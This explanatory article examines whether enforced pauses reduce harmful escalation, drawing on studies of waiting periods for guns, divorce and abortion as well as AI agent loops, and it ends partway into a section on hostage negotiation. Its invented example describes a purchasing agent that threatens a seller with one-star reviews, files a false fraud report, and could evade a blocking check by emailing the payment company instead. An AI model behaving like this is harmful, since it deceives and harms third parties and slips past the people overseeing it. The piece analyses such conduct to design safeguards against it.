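# Do enforced pauses reduce harmful escalation in AI agents and chatbots?

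## What is an enforced pause, and what could it change in a person or in an AI model?

An enforced pause is a delay or stop that a person or AI system cannot skip before acting. Some US states make gun buyers wait before collecting the weapon, consumer law often lets buyers back out of a contract for some days after signing it, and negotiators break off talks overnight when people get angry. These pauses are used for much the same reason. People do some harmful things in a state of mind that soon passes, and a delay gives it time to pass. A pause is milder than a ban because someone who has waited may still go ahead. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment on how people make rules, classes mandatory waiting periods as soft paternalism and limits on risky behaviour as hard paternalism.

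Developers now build similar stops into AI agents and chatbots, in the form of delays, warnings and approval steps. Both use a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent connects the model to software that lets it act, for instance by sending mail, paying bills or filing forms. A chatbot uses the model to converse with a person, sometimes for hours. A pause that helps people control their temper may not work on a program. Whether it does depends on what the pause includes besides waiting.

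### One dispute, three steps

In an invented example, a small company lets an AI agent handle its purchasing. The agent orders forty desk lamps, twelve arrive broken, and the seller refuses to refund them. The company has told the agent to recover the money, so the agent sends a complaint with photographs. The seller refuses again. The agent then threatens that the company will post one-star reviews on every site that lists the shop unless it gets a refund by Friday. When Friday passes without a refund, the agent files a false report with the payment company, claiming that the seller took the money and shipped nothing. The payment company may freeze the seller's account as a result.

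Escalation means moving to an action more hostile, harmful, irreversible or out of bounds than the one before. The dispute escalates twice, from complaint to threat and from threat to false report. The second escalation is worse partly because it is harder to undo. The company can withdraw a threat with one apologetic message, but it can't control what the payment company does with a fraud report.

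The agent works in a repeating cycle called the agent loop. Software gathers the instruction, the order record and the messages so far into the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The model reads the context and proposes an action, such as "send this reply" or "submit this form". Other software carries out the action, the result (perhaps the seller's answer) goes into the context, and the cycle starts again. By the time of the fraud report, the context contains two refusals and the agent's own threat.

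A checkpoint is a fixed place in the loop, or in a chat, where something must happen before the next step. In the lamp dispute, the natural place for one is after the model proposes an action and before the software executes it.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) sets out a loop of this sort line by line. Its agents play a version of the marshmallow test, the experiment in which a child can have one treat now or a better reward for waiting. In each simulated minute, the agent receives the time and a record of earlier answers, writes out a thought, may ask itself a question, and then answers either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". At the line of the loop marked PAUSE, the model stops producing text so that software can return the result of the question. Any effect on the answer comes from the returned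 text, not from a chance to cool off.

### Five things a pause can contain

Suppose the company decides that no fraud report should go out without a pause. It could mean any of these:

- Elapsed time. The software holds the report for a day and then submits it. Nobody looks at it and nothing enters the context.
- Further thinking. Before filing, the model must write out what evidence it has that the seller shipped nothing. An instruction of this kind is a reflection prompt.
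- New information. During the hold, the courier's tracking record arrives and shows a delivery, or the seller offers to pay half.
- A fresh reviewer, meaning a person, or a separate run of a model, that judges the report without having read the quarrel that led to it. The reviewer sees the report and the order record, and notices that the company's own photographs show the lamps. When the reviewer is human and takes over the decision, the step is a referral to a person.
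- A block that the agent cannot skip. The filing tool does not run until some condition holds.

Real pauses usually combine several ingredients. Holding a human clerk's angry letter for a day provides time, probably some thinking, and perhaps a colleague who asks what the letter is about. If the clerk then drops the letter, the outcome alone doesn't show which ingredient was responsible. An agent loop that copies the day's wait but leaves out the colleague may therefore omit the ingredient that made the difference.

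Every enforced pause involves a block while it lasts, but the block can end in different ways. A timer lock opens when the day is over, whatever the report contains. An approval lock stays shut until someone changes the report or accepts it, so it is the only one of the two that can stop a false report for good without the sender changing their mind.

### Why time alone can change a person

A human clerk in the agent's place might be angry after the second refusal. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) grouped anger with hunger, pain and craving as "visceral factors", which feel good or bad in themselves and also change what a person wants. He wrote that anger "increases one's taste for various types of aggressive actions". These states change faster than a person's settled tastes. He argued that people handle mild anger sensibly, but that strong anger produces impulsive acts that they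 may recognise as mistakes while committing them.

He wrote the value of an option as v(x, a, t), where x is what the person gets, a is the strength of the visceral state and t is the delay before x arrives. A pause could work by lowering a, because the anger fades, or by raising t, because the consequences of the choice move further off, and it can do one without the other.

Some of Loewenstein's evidence that excitement fades comes from sales tactics and scams that rush people. Car salesmen insist that the car will be gone tomorrow, and con artists say they need the bank card today, presumably because they know that the excitement will subside.

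Emotions subside at different speeds. Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, asked people how long their recent emotional episodes had lasted. Of 27 emotions, sadness lasted longest and irritation was among the shortest. The importance of the event and the amount of rumination, or repeatedly going over the event, accounted for almost half of the differences in duration. People may misremember durations, but other work also links rumination to lasting anger. *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper* cites earlier experiments in which people relived a provocation by writing about it, and their anger held steady or grew. So a clerk who spends the day rereading the seller's refusals may well be no calmer by the end of it.

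Economists have tested the effect of a delay on spite with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 euros and the other can accept the split or reject it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money and punishes the proposer, so it resembles the clerk's threat on a small scale. In *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), some responders answered at once and others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Acceptance of 1-euro offers was 0% without the delay and 66% with it, and acceptance of 2-euro offers was 16% and 75%. Results did not differ significantly between a questionnaire with neutral questions, such as favourite colours, one like an intelligence test and one about social justice. The effect therefore seems to come from the passage of time, or at least from time spent on something else. These percentages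 are based on few people, because each arm had 42 responders and only those who received low offers count.

A much larger experiment found a much smaller effect than the one in Maastricht, even though the wait was 24 hours instead of ten minutes. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the game online with 1,250 people. Responders who faced a split of 8 to 2 gave an answer, then learned that they could change it the next day. When they played for cash, rejections fell only from 40 out of 94 to 37. When they played for lottery tickets with prizes of 500 euros, rejections fell from 31 out of 112 to 23, a drop of about a quarter.

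The online experiment's sample size is a reason to trust it more, but the two experiments tested different pauses. Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet answered when the delay began, while the online responders had already refused, and taking back a refusal may be harder than never making one. If that explains the difference in results, delaying the clerk's letter should work better before she has told the seller what to expect.

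### Why people don't impose the pause on themselves

An angry clerk often won't choose to wait, even when waiting would help, because people in one emotional state are bad at predicting what they will want in another. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. While she is angry, she expects her present wishes to last, so she sees no point in waiting for a calmer view. The gap also affects calm people, who underestimate how much anger would change their behavior.

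One of Loewenstein's examples of the gap is childbirth. In a study by Christensen-Szalanski, most expectant women said beforehand that they would rather give birth without anaesthesia, but most reversed that decision, always after labour had begun. Even women who had given birth before changed their minds.

The gap also distorts judgements about other people. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues argue in *Changing Places* (2013) that people predict someone else's reaction by first imagining their own. In one of their studies, participants read about three hikers who had to go without food for several days, and 79% mentioned that they had put themselves in the hikers' place. If people misjudge how they would react themselves, they will then misjudge the other person too. A manager who writes the company's rules while calm will tend to underestimate how often an angry clerk will need a pause,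 and will be tempted to make it optional. This is the best psychological argument for a pause that the clerk cannot skip, but it is about people and depends on their having hot and cold states.

### A delay that reverses a choice

Loewenstein's other variable, t, needs no anger at all. Economists have long noticed that people give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used a simple formula for this, which he adapted from earlier work by Phelps and Pollak. Write u₀ for the benefit a person gets today, u₁ for tomorrow's benefit, and so on. The person acts as if to make this sum as large as possible:

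U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ, slightly below 1, shrinks each benefit a little for every day of delay. The factor β, also below 1, shrinks every benefit that comes after today once, regardless of the length of the delay. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Laibson graphed it with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, and the clerk example can use the same values.

Suppose a threat gives her 10 units of satisfaction when it goes out and nothing afterwards. A polite claim gives her no satisfaction but brings a refund worth 15 units one day after it goes out. The table compares three arrangements as they look to her when she chooses.

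| Arrangement | Value of threat | Value of polite claim | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages go out at once | 10 | 0.6 × 0.99 × 15 = 8.91 | Threat |
| She chooses now; the message goes out a day later | 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 = 5.94 | 0.6 × 0.99² × 15 = 8.82 | Polite claim |
| She waits a day, then chooses, and the message goes out at once | 10 | 8.91 | Threat |

In the second row, β multiplies both options, so it no longer favours the threat. In general, the delay reverses her choice whenever A, her satisfaction from the threat, lies between βδB and δB, where B is the refund. Here that range is 8.91 to 14.85. If A is higher, she sends the threat with or without the delay. Without the special weight on today (β = 1), she would have chosen the polite claim from the start.

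The third row is surprising because a wait before the choice does nothing in this model. Acting immediately will be just as tempting tomorrow. The delay helps only if it comes between the choice and its effect, and if she cannot replace the message at the last minute. Laibson's paper has a financial version of the second row, in which an asset takes one period to sell, so deciding to sell it today cannot pay for spending today.

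People do not behave quite as the third row predicts. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, asked 122 online workers to divide a set of tedious tasks between two work periods. Putting tasks off usually increased the total number. Workers who chose as soon as they knew the terms put all the tasks in the first period in 46% of their choices. Among workers who learned the terms and then had to wait an hour before choosing, the figure was 73%. The wait made a difference only when workers already knew the terms. Another group waited an hour before learning them, and divided the work much as the group with no wait did.

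The same experiment also tested the arrangement in the table's second row, in which workers decided immediately about two future periods. This had only 40% of the effect of waiting, even though the formula predicts that it should help and that waiting should not. Imas and colleagues attribute the effect of waiting to thinking about the particular choice, and a laboratory repeat supports this explanation. Workers who waited again made less short-sighted choices, but they did no better on an unannounced general test of careful reasoning.

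These workers had no anger to cool. Together with the ultimatum games, the results suggest that a pause can act on a person in at least two ways, by letting a feeling weaken or by giving the person time to think the choice through. Loewenstein doubted that discounting could explain most impulsive behaviour. The discounting formula doesn't explain why anger and hunger make people so much more impulsive than other states do, or why the smell from a cookie shop sells cookies.

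### Why waiting alone leaves a model where it was

A language model, once its developers have finished training it, is a fixed calculation. Text goes in, and a set of probabilities for the next piece of text comes out. Software picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. For an agent, the result amounts to a probability for each action it might propose:

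P(action | context)

The bar means "given". Suppose that with the whole lamp dispute in its context, the model proposes the false fraud report 20% of the time. If the software waits a day before prompting the model for the proposal, the model computes nothing in the meantime. Unlike Loewenstein's formula, this one has no a that can decay. The context still contains the same two refusals and threat, word for word, so the probability is still 20%. If hostile text in the context makes hostile output more likely, that effect stays just as strong for as long as the text remains there.

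A second request can still produce a different answer because the software draws again from the same probabilities, but that difference is due to chance, not the wait. A checkpoint that discards each proposal and asks again, without adding anything to the context, can make things worse by giving the model more chances to propose the fraud report. If each draw has a 20% chance of producing it, the probability that five independent draws produce it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

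The argument has limits, and each of them runs through something other than the clock.

Circumstances may change during the pause. For example, the refund may arrive in the company's account. This helps only if that information is added to the agent's context. Otherwise the agent files a fraud report over money the company already has.

Other parties may act during the pause. The seller may apologise or answer the threat with one of its own, and the deadline for an ordinary refund claim may pass.

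During a pause, an engineer may edit the model's context, deleting the quarrel and leaving only the order record. Many agent systems also shorten long contexts automatically, and may replace two rude emails with a summary such as "seller has refused twice". Adding a timestamp changes the context too. Manakina and colleagues had to tell their agents in words how many minutes had passed because, they write, language models "do not have an inherent concept of time". A line saying that a day has passed might make calmer output more likely, because people calm down overnight in much of the human writing that models train on. If so, the effect would come from the line itself, and adding it one second after the threat would work just as well.

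The company might also switch to another model during the hold. The new model would calculate its probabilities differently, so they can't be inferred from the old model's.

Further thinking works like an edit, because whatever a model writes before it acts becomes part of the context for the action. A reflection prompt can therefore change the probabilities where a bare wait cannot, but the formula doesn't determine the direction of the change. The model may write "the photographs show that the lamps arrived" or a fluent argument for punishing the seller. In Manakina and colleagues' marshmallow test, forced self-questioning made agents more likely to take the early reward.

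### Warnings that stop the action and warnings that don't

A person or software may also judge the proposed action during a pause. An advisory check records or shows a warning but lets the action proceed. A binding check blocks the action until someone changes or approves it. In the lamp dispute, an advisory check might log "accusation contradicts order record" while the report still goes to the payment company. A binding check with the same warning would stop the report from being sent. A timer lock is neither kind of check, because it delays the action without judging it.

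The chance that a false report goes out equals the chance that the model proposes one, times the chance that the software carries out the proposal. With no check, that is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An advisory warning that only goes into a log changes neither chance, unless a person reads the log in time. A warning that goes into the model's context may change the first, depending on how the model responds. A binding check lowers the second. If it catches nine false reports in ten, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, even if the model proposes them just as often.

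That last figure holds only if the agent has no route other than the fraud form. An agent with an email account could send the same accusation to the payment company's support desk, bypassing a check that covers only the form. A binding check also causes a delay every time it is triggered, and it will sometimes delay a true report. If the seller really is a swindler, the money can disappear during a day's hold. Friction is the time, effort and annoyance that a pause causes, whether or not it prevents harm.

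### What to expect if this is right

The account so far makes predictions, and some of them could easily turn out wrong.

- Among people, waits should reduce harmful acts that spring from a passing state, and should do much less about acts that someone has planned. They should work better before the person has committed to a course than after, and worse when the person spends the wait brooding.
- Among models, a wait that adds nothing to the context should leave the rate of escalation where it was, apart from chance. A steady drop after a bare delay, with the same model and an identical context, would count heavily against the argument.
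- Reflection prompts should have mixed effects on models, and the effects should depend on what the prompt directs the model to write about. "Consider your options" and "list the evidence that the seller shipped nothing" are different interventions.
- A reviewer who has not read the quarrel should stop more bad actions than one who has, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. The opposite could happen where the history contains the very fact that shows the action to be wrong.
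- Binding checks should cut the number of harmful actions that go through even when the model's proposals stay the same, and some of the blocked actions should reappear on routes without a check. Advisory checks should help only as far as someone, or the model itself, responds to the warning.

Long chats are an unusual case because they involve both a person and a model. An hour's break may calm the person, but the chatbot's next reply still starts from the same transcript, plus whatever the person types on coming back.

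## Do waiting periods and cooling-off laws change what people do?

In much of the United States, a person can buy a handgun and take it home the same day. Some states make the buyer wait, typically two to seven days. Nothing else has to happen in that time. If rage and despair fade, some people who buy a gun while feeling either should no longer feel that way by the time they can collect it, and fewer people should die.

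Researchers can use decades of death records to test whether waiting periods reduce gun deaths, but the records don't show who changed their mind. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, suggested three ways a wait could reduce these deaths. The buyer's anger or suicidal impulse may pass. The opportunity for violence may pass, for instance because the intended victim has left town. Or people with a temporary motive to do harm may not try to buy a gun if they can't get it that day. A wait may also deter buyers of every sort because it is inconvenient. Gun dealers who sued over Maine's waiting period said it had cost them significant business.

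### How to measure the effect of a wait

Simply comparing states that have a waiting period with states that don't gives a misleading answer. When Maine's legislators debated the 72-hour wait that the state later adopted, supporters cited a report that states with such laws had 51% fewer gun suicides, according to *Beckwith v. Frey* (2026), a ruling on the law by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, a review of suicide policy, explains that states with strict gun laws generally have fewer guns to begin with, so they would have fewer gun suicides even if the laws did nothing.

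Luca and colleagues followed each state over time, recording every change in handgun waiting laws from 1970 to 2014. In that period, 44 states had a wait at some point (counting the District of Columbia as a state). Invented numbers can illustrate their method, difference-in-differences. Suppose gun homicides fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100,000 adults in a state that adopts a wait, and from 6 to 5.4 in states that change nothing. The adopting state kept 75% of its old rate and the others kept 90%. Dividing 0.75 by 0.90 gives 0.83, so they would attribute a 17% fall to the wait and the rest to whatever was lowering homicide everywhere.

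To do this for all states and years at once, they fitted the equation

rₛₜ = αₛ + λₜ + βWₛₜ + γBₛₜ + δXₛₜ + εₛₜ

Here r is the natural logarithm of the death rate in state s and year t. α accounts for permanent differences between states, and λ accounts for changes that affected all states in a given year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 if not, B does the same for background checks, and X stands for factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. ε is the error term. The estimated effect of a waiting period, β, is −0.186 for gun homicides. Because r is a logarithm, this means multiplying the death rate by e^(−0.186) = 0.83, which is 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in a state with an average number of gun deaths. The standard error of 0.071 gives a 95% range from roughly 5% to 28% fewer.

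These findings depend on the assumption that, without the new law, homicide in the adopting states would have followed the same trend as elsewhere. Homicides without guns barely changed, which is some evidence for this. A general drop in violence, from better policing for example, should have reduced stabbings too. The lack of change also suggests that people who couldn't get a gun quickly did not kill by other means.

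Luca and colleagues estimated the effect year by year and concluded that it appears only once a state adopts a waiting period, but homicide may already have been falling. Their estimates show gun homicide 4% lower two years before adoption, 7% lower one year before, 10% lower in the year of adoption and 16% lower the year after. The differences before adoption are small enough to be noise, but the steady decline could also mean that homicide had started to fall in these states for some other reason. When the researchers allowed each state its own long-run trend, the estimate with full controls shrank from 17% to about 12% and remained statistically significant.

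### The Brady Act as a natural experiment

States may adopt gun laws when violence is changing for other reasons, which makes the laws' effects hard to isolate. The federal Brady Act partly avoided this problem. From February 1994, it required background checks on handguns bought from licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to carry them out. An instant national check replaced the wait in November 1998. Luca and colleagues identified 19 states that had a waiting period in those years only because of the federal law. Comparing these states with the rest between 1990 and 1998, they again found 17% fewer gun homicides under a waiting period, along with 6% fewer gun suicides.

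Ludwig and Cook had reached a different result in a 2000 study of the same law, published in the medical journal JAMA. They found no significant difference in homicide or overall suicide between states subject to the Brady Act and exempt states. Gun suicide among people aged 55 and over did fall, and it fell more where the act introduced both a waiting period and a background check than where it introduced only a background check.

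The two teams disagreed about which states the act had changed, and Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently. Tennessee, for example, already had a fifteen-day wait when the act took effect. Idaho's wait lasted only from February to May 1994, before the state switched to an instant check. Counting such states as places where a five-day wait began would dilute a real effect, because their buyers faced no new delay for most of the period.

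The reclassification looks careful, and the researchers cite a statute or official report for nearly every change. But the Brady result depends on which variables the equation includes. With only the waiting period included, the estimated fall in gun homicides is about 10% and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate rises to 16% when background checks are added as a separate term and to 17% with the full set of controls. Cook was fairly positive about the newer work, grading the science on waiting periods "a B or B-plus" in Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*.

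### Was it the delay or the background check?

Background checks may prevent deaths by refusing guns to people with a criminal record or another disqualification, whatever their mood. The Brady Act introduced background checks and waiting periods together, so either could have caused a fall in deaths.

Luca and colleagues could separate the effects of waiting periods and background checks because some states gained only one of them under the act. By their classification, eight states, including Colorado and Pennsylvania, gained checks but not a wait, either because they already had one or because they ran an instant check. When the analysis included both measures, waiting periods were associated with fewer gun homicides, and checks showed no clear effect. This is decent evidence for waiting periods but weak evidence against checks, because the margin of error for checks allows for a 20% change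 in either direction. The researchers also counted a state as having a waiting period if its permit system delayed purchases. Permits involve more than waiting, so those other requirements could account for some of the effect, but the researchers report that it was not confined to permit states.

Wisconsin offers a cleaner comparison. In June 2015 it repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns, while federal law still required a background check. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) estimated the repeal's effect on handgun suicides. The usual technique is to build a "synthetic" Wisconsin, a weighted average of other states whose suicide rate tracked Wisconsin's before the repeal, and compare its rate with the real state's afterwards. That failed here because Wisconsin's rate was often the highest in the group, and an average of lower rates can't match it. Powell therefore also built synthetic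 versions of the other states, using Wisconsin in the averages. If an average that included Wisconsin matched Iowa's rate before the repeal and rose above it afterwards, the gap is also evidence of the repeal's effect in Wisconsin.

By this method, handgun suicides were about 30% higher over the four years after the repeal. A result that strong would occur by chance a little less than one time in twenty (p = 0.046), which just meets the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The estimate also rests on one repeal in one state, compared with eight others. Indiana and Mississippi carry more than half the weight in Powell's results but are missing from the paper's list of comparison states. That may be a labelling error, but it makes the exact figure harder to rely on.

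### Homicide or suicide?

Other researchers have since used more years, smaller areas or different statistics, and most of them find the effect in suicides.

Griffin Edwards and colleagues (2018) looked at state laws from 1990 to 2013. As UAB, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, summarised their results, purchase delays do not prevent homicides but could save hundreds or even thousands of people a year from suicide. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated ten gun policies together. Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, used county records, and so did Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*

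| Study | Data | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | States, 1970–2014 | 17% fewer | 7–11% fewer, but not in every version |
| Luca and colleagues | Brady wait, 1990–1998 | 17% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Griffin Edwards and colleagues | States, 1990–2013 | No reduction | 2–7% fewer |
| Schell and colleagues | States, 1981–2019 | 1% fewer (range: 13% fewer to 14% more) | 2% fewer (range: 9% fewer to 6% more) |
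| Arnold and Priestley | Counties, 1991–2019 | Not studied | 5% fewer |
| Hadah and colleagues | Counties, 1959–2019 | Not studied | 12% fewer |

Schell and colleagues' homicide estimate is the most serious challenge to the 17% figure, which lies outside their 95% range. They predicted each year's death rate from the rates in the previous two years and 28 characteristics of the state, including gun ownership. They then looked for departures from the prediction in the first five years of a new policy, rather than comparing average death rates before and after a law. They estimate a 53% chance that waiting periods reduce gun homicides at all.

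Schell and colleagues' model does lean towards small effects. It assumes, based on a survey of experts, that a single gun law is unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. But neither this assumption nor the five-year window can easily explain the whole gap. In Luca and colleagues' yearly figures, nearly all of the fall had happened by one year after adoption, so a five-year window should have captured it.

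Luca and colleagues' paper is cautious about suicide. When they gave each state its own trend and added the full controls, the fall in gun suicides disappeared, and an increase in other suicides offset whatever fall there was. But in *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation*, a memo to Vermont legislators, Malhotra, Poliquin and Luca (2020) wrote that waits reduce gun suicides by 7–11% and would prevent 950 of them a year if all the remaining states adopted one, without mentioning that the result depends on the statistical model.

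The 12% figure from Hadah and colleagues is based on the most data, but some of their other numbers are inconsistent. They report a drop of 0.92 gun suicides per 100,000 people overall and of 14.4 per 100,000 among white people. White people make up most of the population, so a fall that large among them would have produced a far larger fall overall. In states that repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. A law about collecting guns should not mainly affect suicides without guns, so something else was probably raising suicides in those states at the same time. Hadah and colleagues list several possible reasons why adoption and repeal had different effects, but say they cannot decide among them.

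They also found that each extra day of waiting was associated with fewer gun suicides. But Luca and colleagues had found that waits of two or three days were about as effective as waits of four to seven, according to Pacific Standard. The disagreement matters because longer waits are more burdensome.

The research organisation RAND (2026) has finished a decade of reviewing gun policy research, and its last edition draws on 207 studies. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides and total suicides. The homicide ratings are strange, since a gun law's effect should be clearest in gun deaths. They probably reflect which outcomes the studies happened to measure.

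Waiting periods probably reduce gun suicides modestly, perhaps by around 5%, while their effect on homicides could be large or nothing. The idea that people act in a passing state also fits suicide best. Psychiatrists who supported Maine's law cited a study in which 70% of people who survived a serious attempt said that less than an hour passed between the thought and the act. That short interval may also explain why the effect isn't larger, since a waiting period doesn't delay someone in crisis who already owns a gun.

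### The buyer who is in danger

Some people want a gun quickly because someone is threatening them. Andrea Beckwith, the lead plaintiff against Maine's three-day waiting period, runs a school that teaches self-defence to victims of domestic violence. Before the law, the school helped women facing credible and imminent threats to arm themselves at once. These women may now have to wait during the days when they are in the most danger. Another plaintiff, a trained gun owner who passed her background check immediately, had to make an eighty-mile drive twice in three days, once to buy the gun and once to collect it.

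The Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence took the other side. Its representative told legislators that advocates advise victims against getting a gun as part of a safety plan, because an abuser is more likely to use it against them than they are to use it effectively. The coalition also said it could keep victims safe during the 72-hour wait. The wait doesn't apply to sales between family members or to temporary loans and rentals.

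Death statistics offer a little evidence on this. If many people were dying because they had to wait for a gun, those deaths would be in the homicide totals, and none of the studies above finds that waits raise homicides. But a larger number of lives saved could offset a few such deaths in the totals, which also leave out assaults that the victim survived. The coalition's reply is about victims in general, although the objection is about particular women who have judged their own danger. Exempting buyers who have a protective order would partly answer the objection, but people in danger would have to get the order first.

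Courts have mostly considered whether a wait infringes the constitutional right to keep and bear arms, rather than whether it changes what people do. The First Circuit thought Maine's 72-hour wait was likely constitutional, and noted that the challengers had not contested the state's evidence on suicide and homicide. In their petition to the Supreme Court, *Beckwith v. Frey* (2026), the challengers argued that making people cool off before they exercise a right has no basis in American tradition. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2026, so the wait stays in force while the lawsuit continues (WGAN, *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period*, 2026). A month later, a federal court halted New Mexico's seven-day wait, according to Cam Edwards's *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (2026).

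### When people have already decided

Laws also impose waits on people who may have been considering a decision for months. Their feelings may have cooled before the wait begins, so these laws ought to change fewer minds, and the delay burdens the people who go ahead anyway.

**Divorce.** Since 2008, South Korean couples who agree to divorce have had to wait three months if they have young children, or one month if they don't, before a court will confirm it. Korean courts reported that more couples withdrew their applications once the wait applied. In January 2021, China introduced a 30-day wait for couples who divorce by agreement at a registry office. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the wait. Both must then return in person for the certificate within another 30 days, or the application lapses.

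China's Ministry of Civil Affairs counted about 3.7 million registry divorces in 2020 and 2.1 million in 2021, a fall of 43%. That is more than twice the largest effect in the table of gun studies, but couples making up doesn't explain all of it. Some couples had hurried to divorce before the rule began, some missed the second appointment, and in other cases one spouse blocked a divorce the other still wanted. Divorces through the courts, which the wait doesn't cover, rose from about 600,000 to 700,000. By 2023 registry divorces had risen again to about 2.6 million.

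Chinese legislators defended the wait as a way to protect families and children and to stop couples from divorcing rashly after a quarrel and both regretting it. Critics objected that it traps victims of violence with their abusers, and the legislators replied that a victim can sue for divorce and skip the wait. But suing is slow, and Chinese judges often refuse a first petition. Korean courts can deal with the problem more directly by shortening or waiving the wait where there is violence.

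**Abortion.** Utah requires 72 hours between an information visit and an abortion. In a study published in 2016, Sarah Roberts and colleagues recruited 500 women at their information visits and reached 309 of them three weeks later. Of the 309, 86% had had the abortion and 8% were no longer seeking one. Most of the others had miscarried, had turned out not to be pregnant, or were still undecided or trying to arrange it. The study had no comparison group without a wait, so the results can't show how many of the 8% would have decided against an abortion anyway. The wait averaged eight days rather than three because women had to fit a second visit around work, travel and the clinic's timetable. Roberts and colleagues described the burden as extra expense, logistical trouble and more time spent dwelling on a decision already made.

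In 2015, Tennessee began requiring women to make a separate counselling visit at least 48 hours before an abortion. Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres (2021) compared the state with others and found that the share of abortions performed in the second trimester rose by 53% to 69%. Later abortions cost more and carry more medical risk. The number of abortions may also have fallen, though that estimate was less certain. Any fall may have happened because some women couldn't make a second trip, for example if they couldn't get another day off work, rather than because they changed their minds.

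Supporters of abortion waiting periods argue that the decision is serious and irreversible, that some women make it under pressure from a partner or parent or without full information, and that a short time to reflect is a small burden by comparison. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1992, when it upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait. On this view, the law is for the minority who are unsure, and 8% is not a trivial share. The argument is harder to defend for the large majority in Utah who went ahead, on average eight days later.

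**Purchases at home.** Consumer law usually puts the delay after the decision. Under a US Federal Trade Commission rule from the 1970s, someone who buys from a door-to-door seller has three business days to cancel. The reasoning, which is close to Loewenstein's remarks on car salesmen, is that the seller picks the moment, and the buyer had no plan to shop and can't compare prices. Yet sellers surveyed by the law professor Jeff Sovern for a 2014 article on forty years of written cancellation notices reported that buyers rarely cancelled.

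Low cancellation rates have at least three possible explanations. Buyers may be happy with what they bought. They may regret it but not get round to cancelling, or not have read the notice. Or sellers may behave better because a cheated customer could cancel, in which case the right works even if nobody uses it. The third explanation is the best defence of these rules, but counting cancellations can neither confirm nor refute it. The only inconvenience to satisfied customers is a small one, which is that some sellers hold back delivery until the three days are up.

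### What makes a wait effective

Impulsiveness partly explains when a delay changes what people do. Suicide is often impulsive, and delay reduces it, while most women at a Utah clinic had already decided and did as they had planned. But buying a vacuum cleaner from a door-to-door seller is also impulsive, and those buyers seldom cancel.

The difference seems to be what happens if the person does nothing. A gun buyer who doesn't go back to the shop never gets the gun, and a Chinese couple who miss the second appointment stay married. But a customer who does nothing keeps the vacuum cleaner and pays for it. The online ultimatum game fits this pattern, since few of the people who had refused an offer reversed their refusal a day later. When a step doesn't happen unless the person acts again, a wait prevents it for people who have lost interest as well as people who have changed their minds.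 It has much less effect on people who are sure, which is why so many women in Utah came back.

An arrangement of this kind could work on an AI agent even though the agent has no temper to cool. The purchasing agent proposes a false fraud report 20% of the time, and a delay alone doesn't change that risk. Suppose the software instead discards the report unless the agent proposes it again from the same starting context. If the two runs are independent, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. True reports would also have to be proposed twice.

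A waiting period's effect also depends on whether people can get around it. Arnold and Priestley found no statistically significant fall in suicides in counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period. The whole effect came from counties further away. Someone near the border can presumably drive across to buy a gun, just as the purchasing agent could email the payment company when the fraud form was blocked. Arnold and Priestley controlled for other gun laws and for the make-up of each county's population. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) notes that their results favour regional or national waiting periods over a patchwork of state laws.

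A waiting period for guns can save lives even if people switch to another method of suicide, as long as that method is less lethal. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with a little over half for the other common methods listed in the review of suicide policy. If a hundred people who would have used a gun all switched to one of those methods, roughly 35 fewer would die. Some of them would also not make an attempt at all if they had to wait a few days.

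## Why do hostage negotiators play for time, and does it work?

Police who surround a hostage taker make everyone wait, but unlike a gun buyer during a waiting period, the hostage taker has a negotiator talking to him the whole time. American police took up this approach in the 1970s. During the 1972 Munich Olympics, West German police tried to ambush the gunmen holding nine Israeli hostages, and all nine hostages died. The next year, the New York police set up a team trained to surround a hostage taker and keep talking.

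Playing for time goes against police habits. Noesner and Dolan (1992) observed in *First Responder Negotiation Training* that officers learn from their first day to take the initiative when life is in danger, although an immediate, aggressive response is sometimes wrong.

### What a negotiator does with the hours

In *Transitions in Negotiation*, Wells, an experienced crisis negotiator, gives the example of an upset father who has barricaded himself and his daughter inside the family home and is threatening to kill her and himself.

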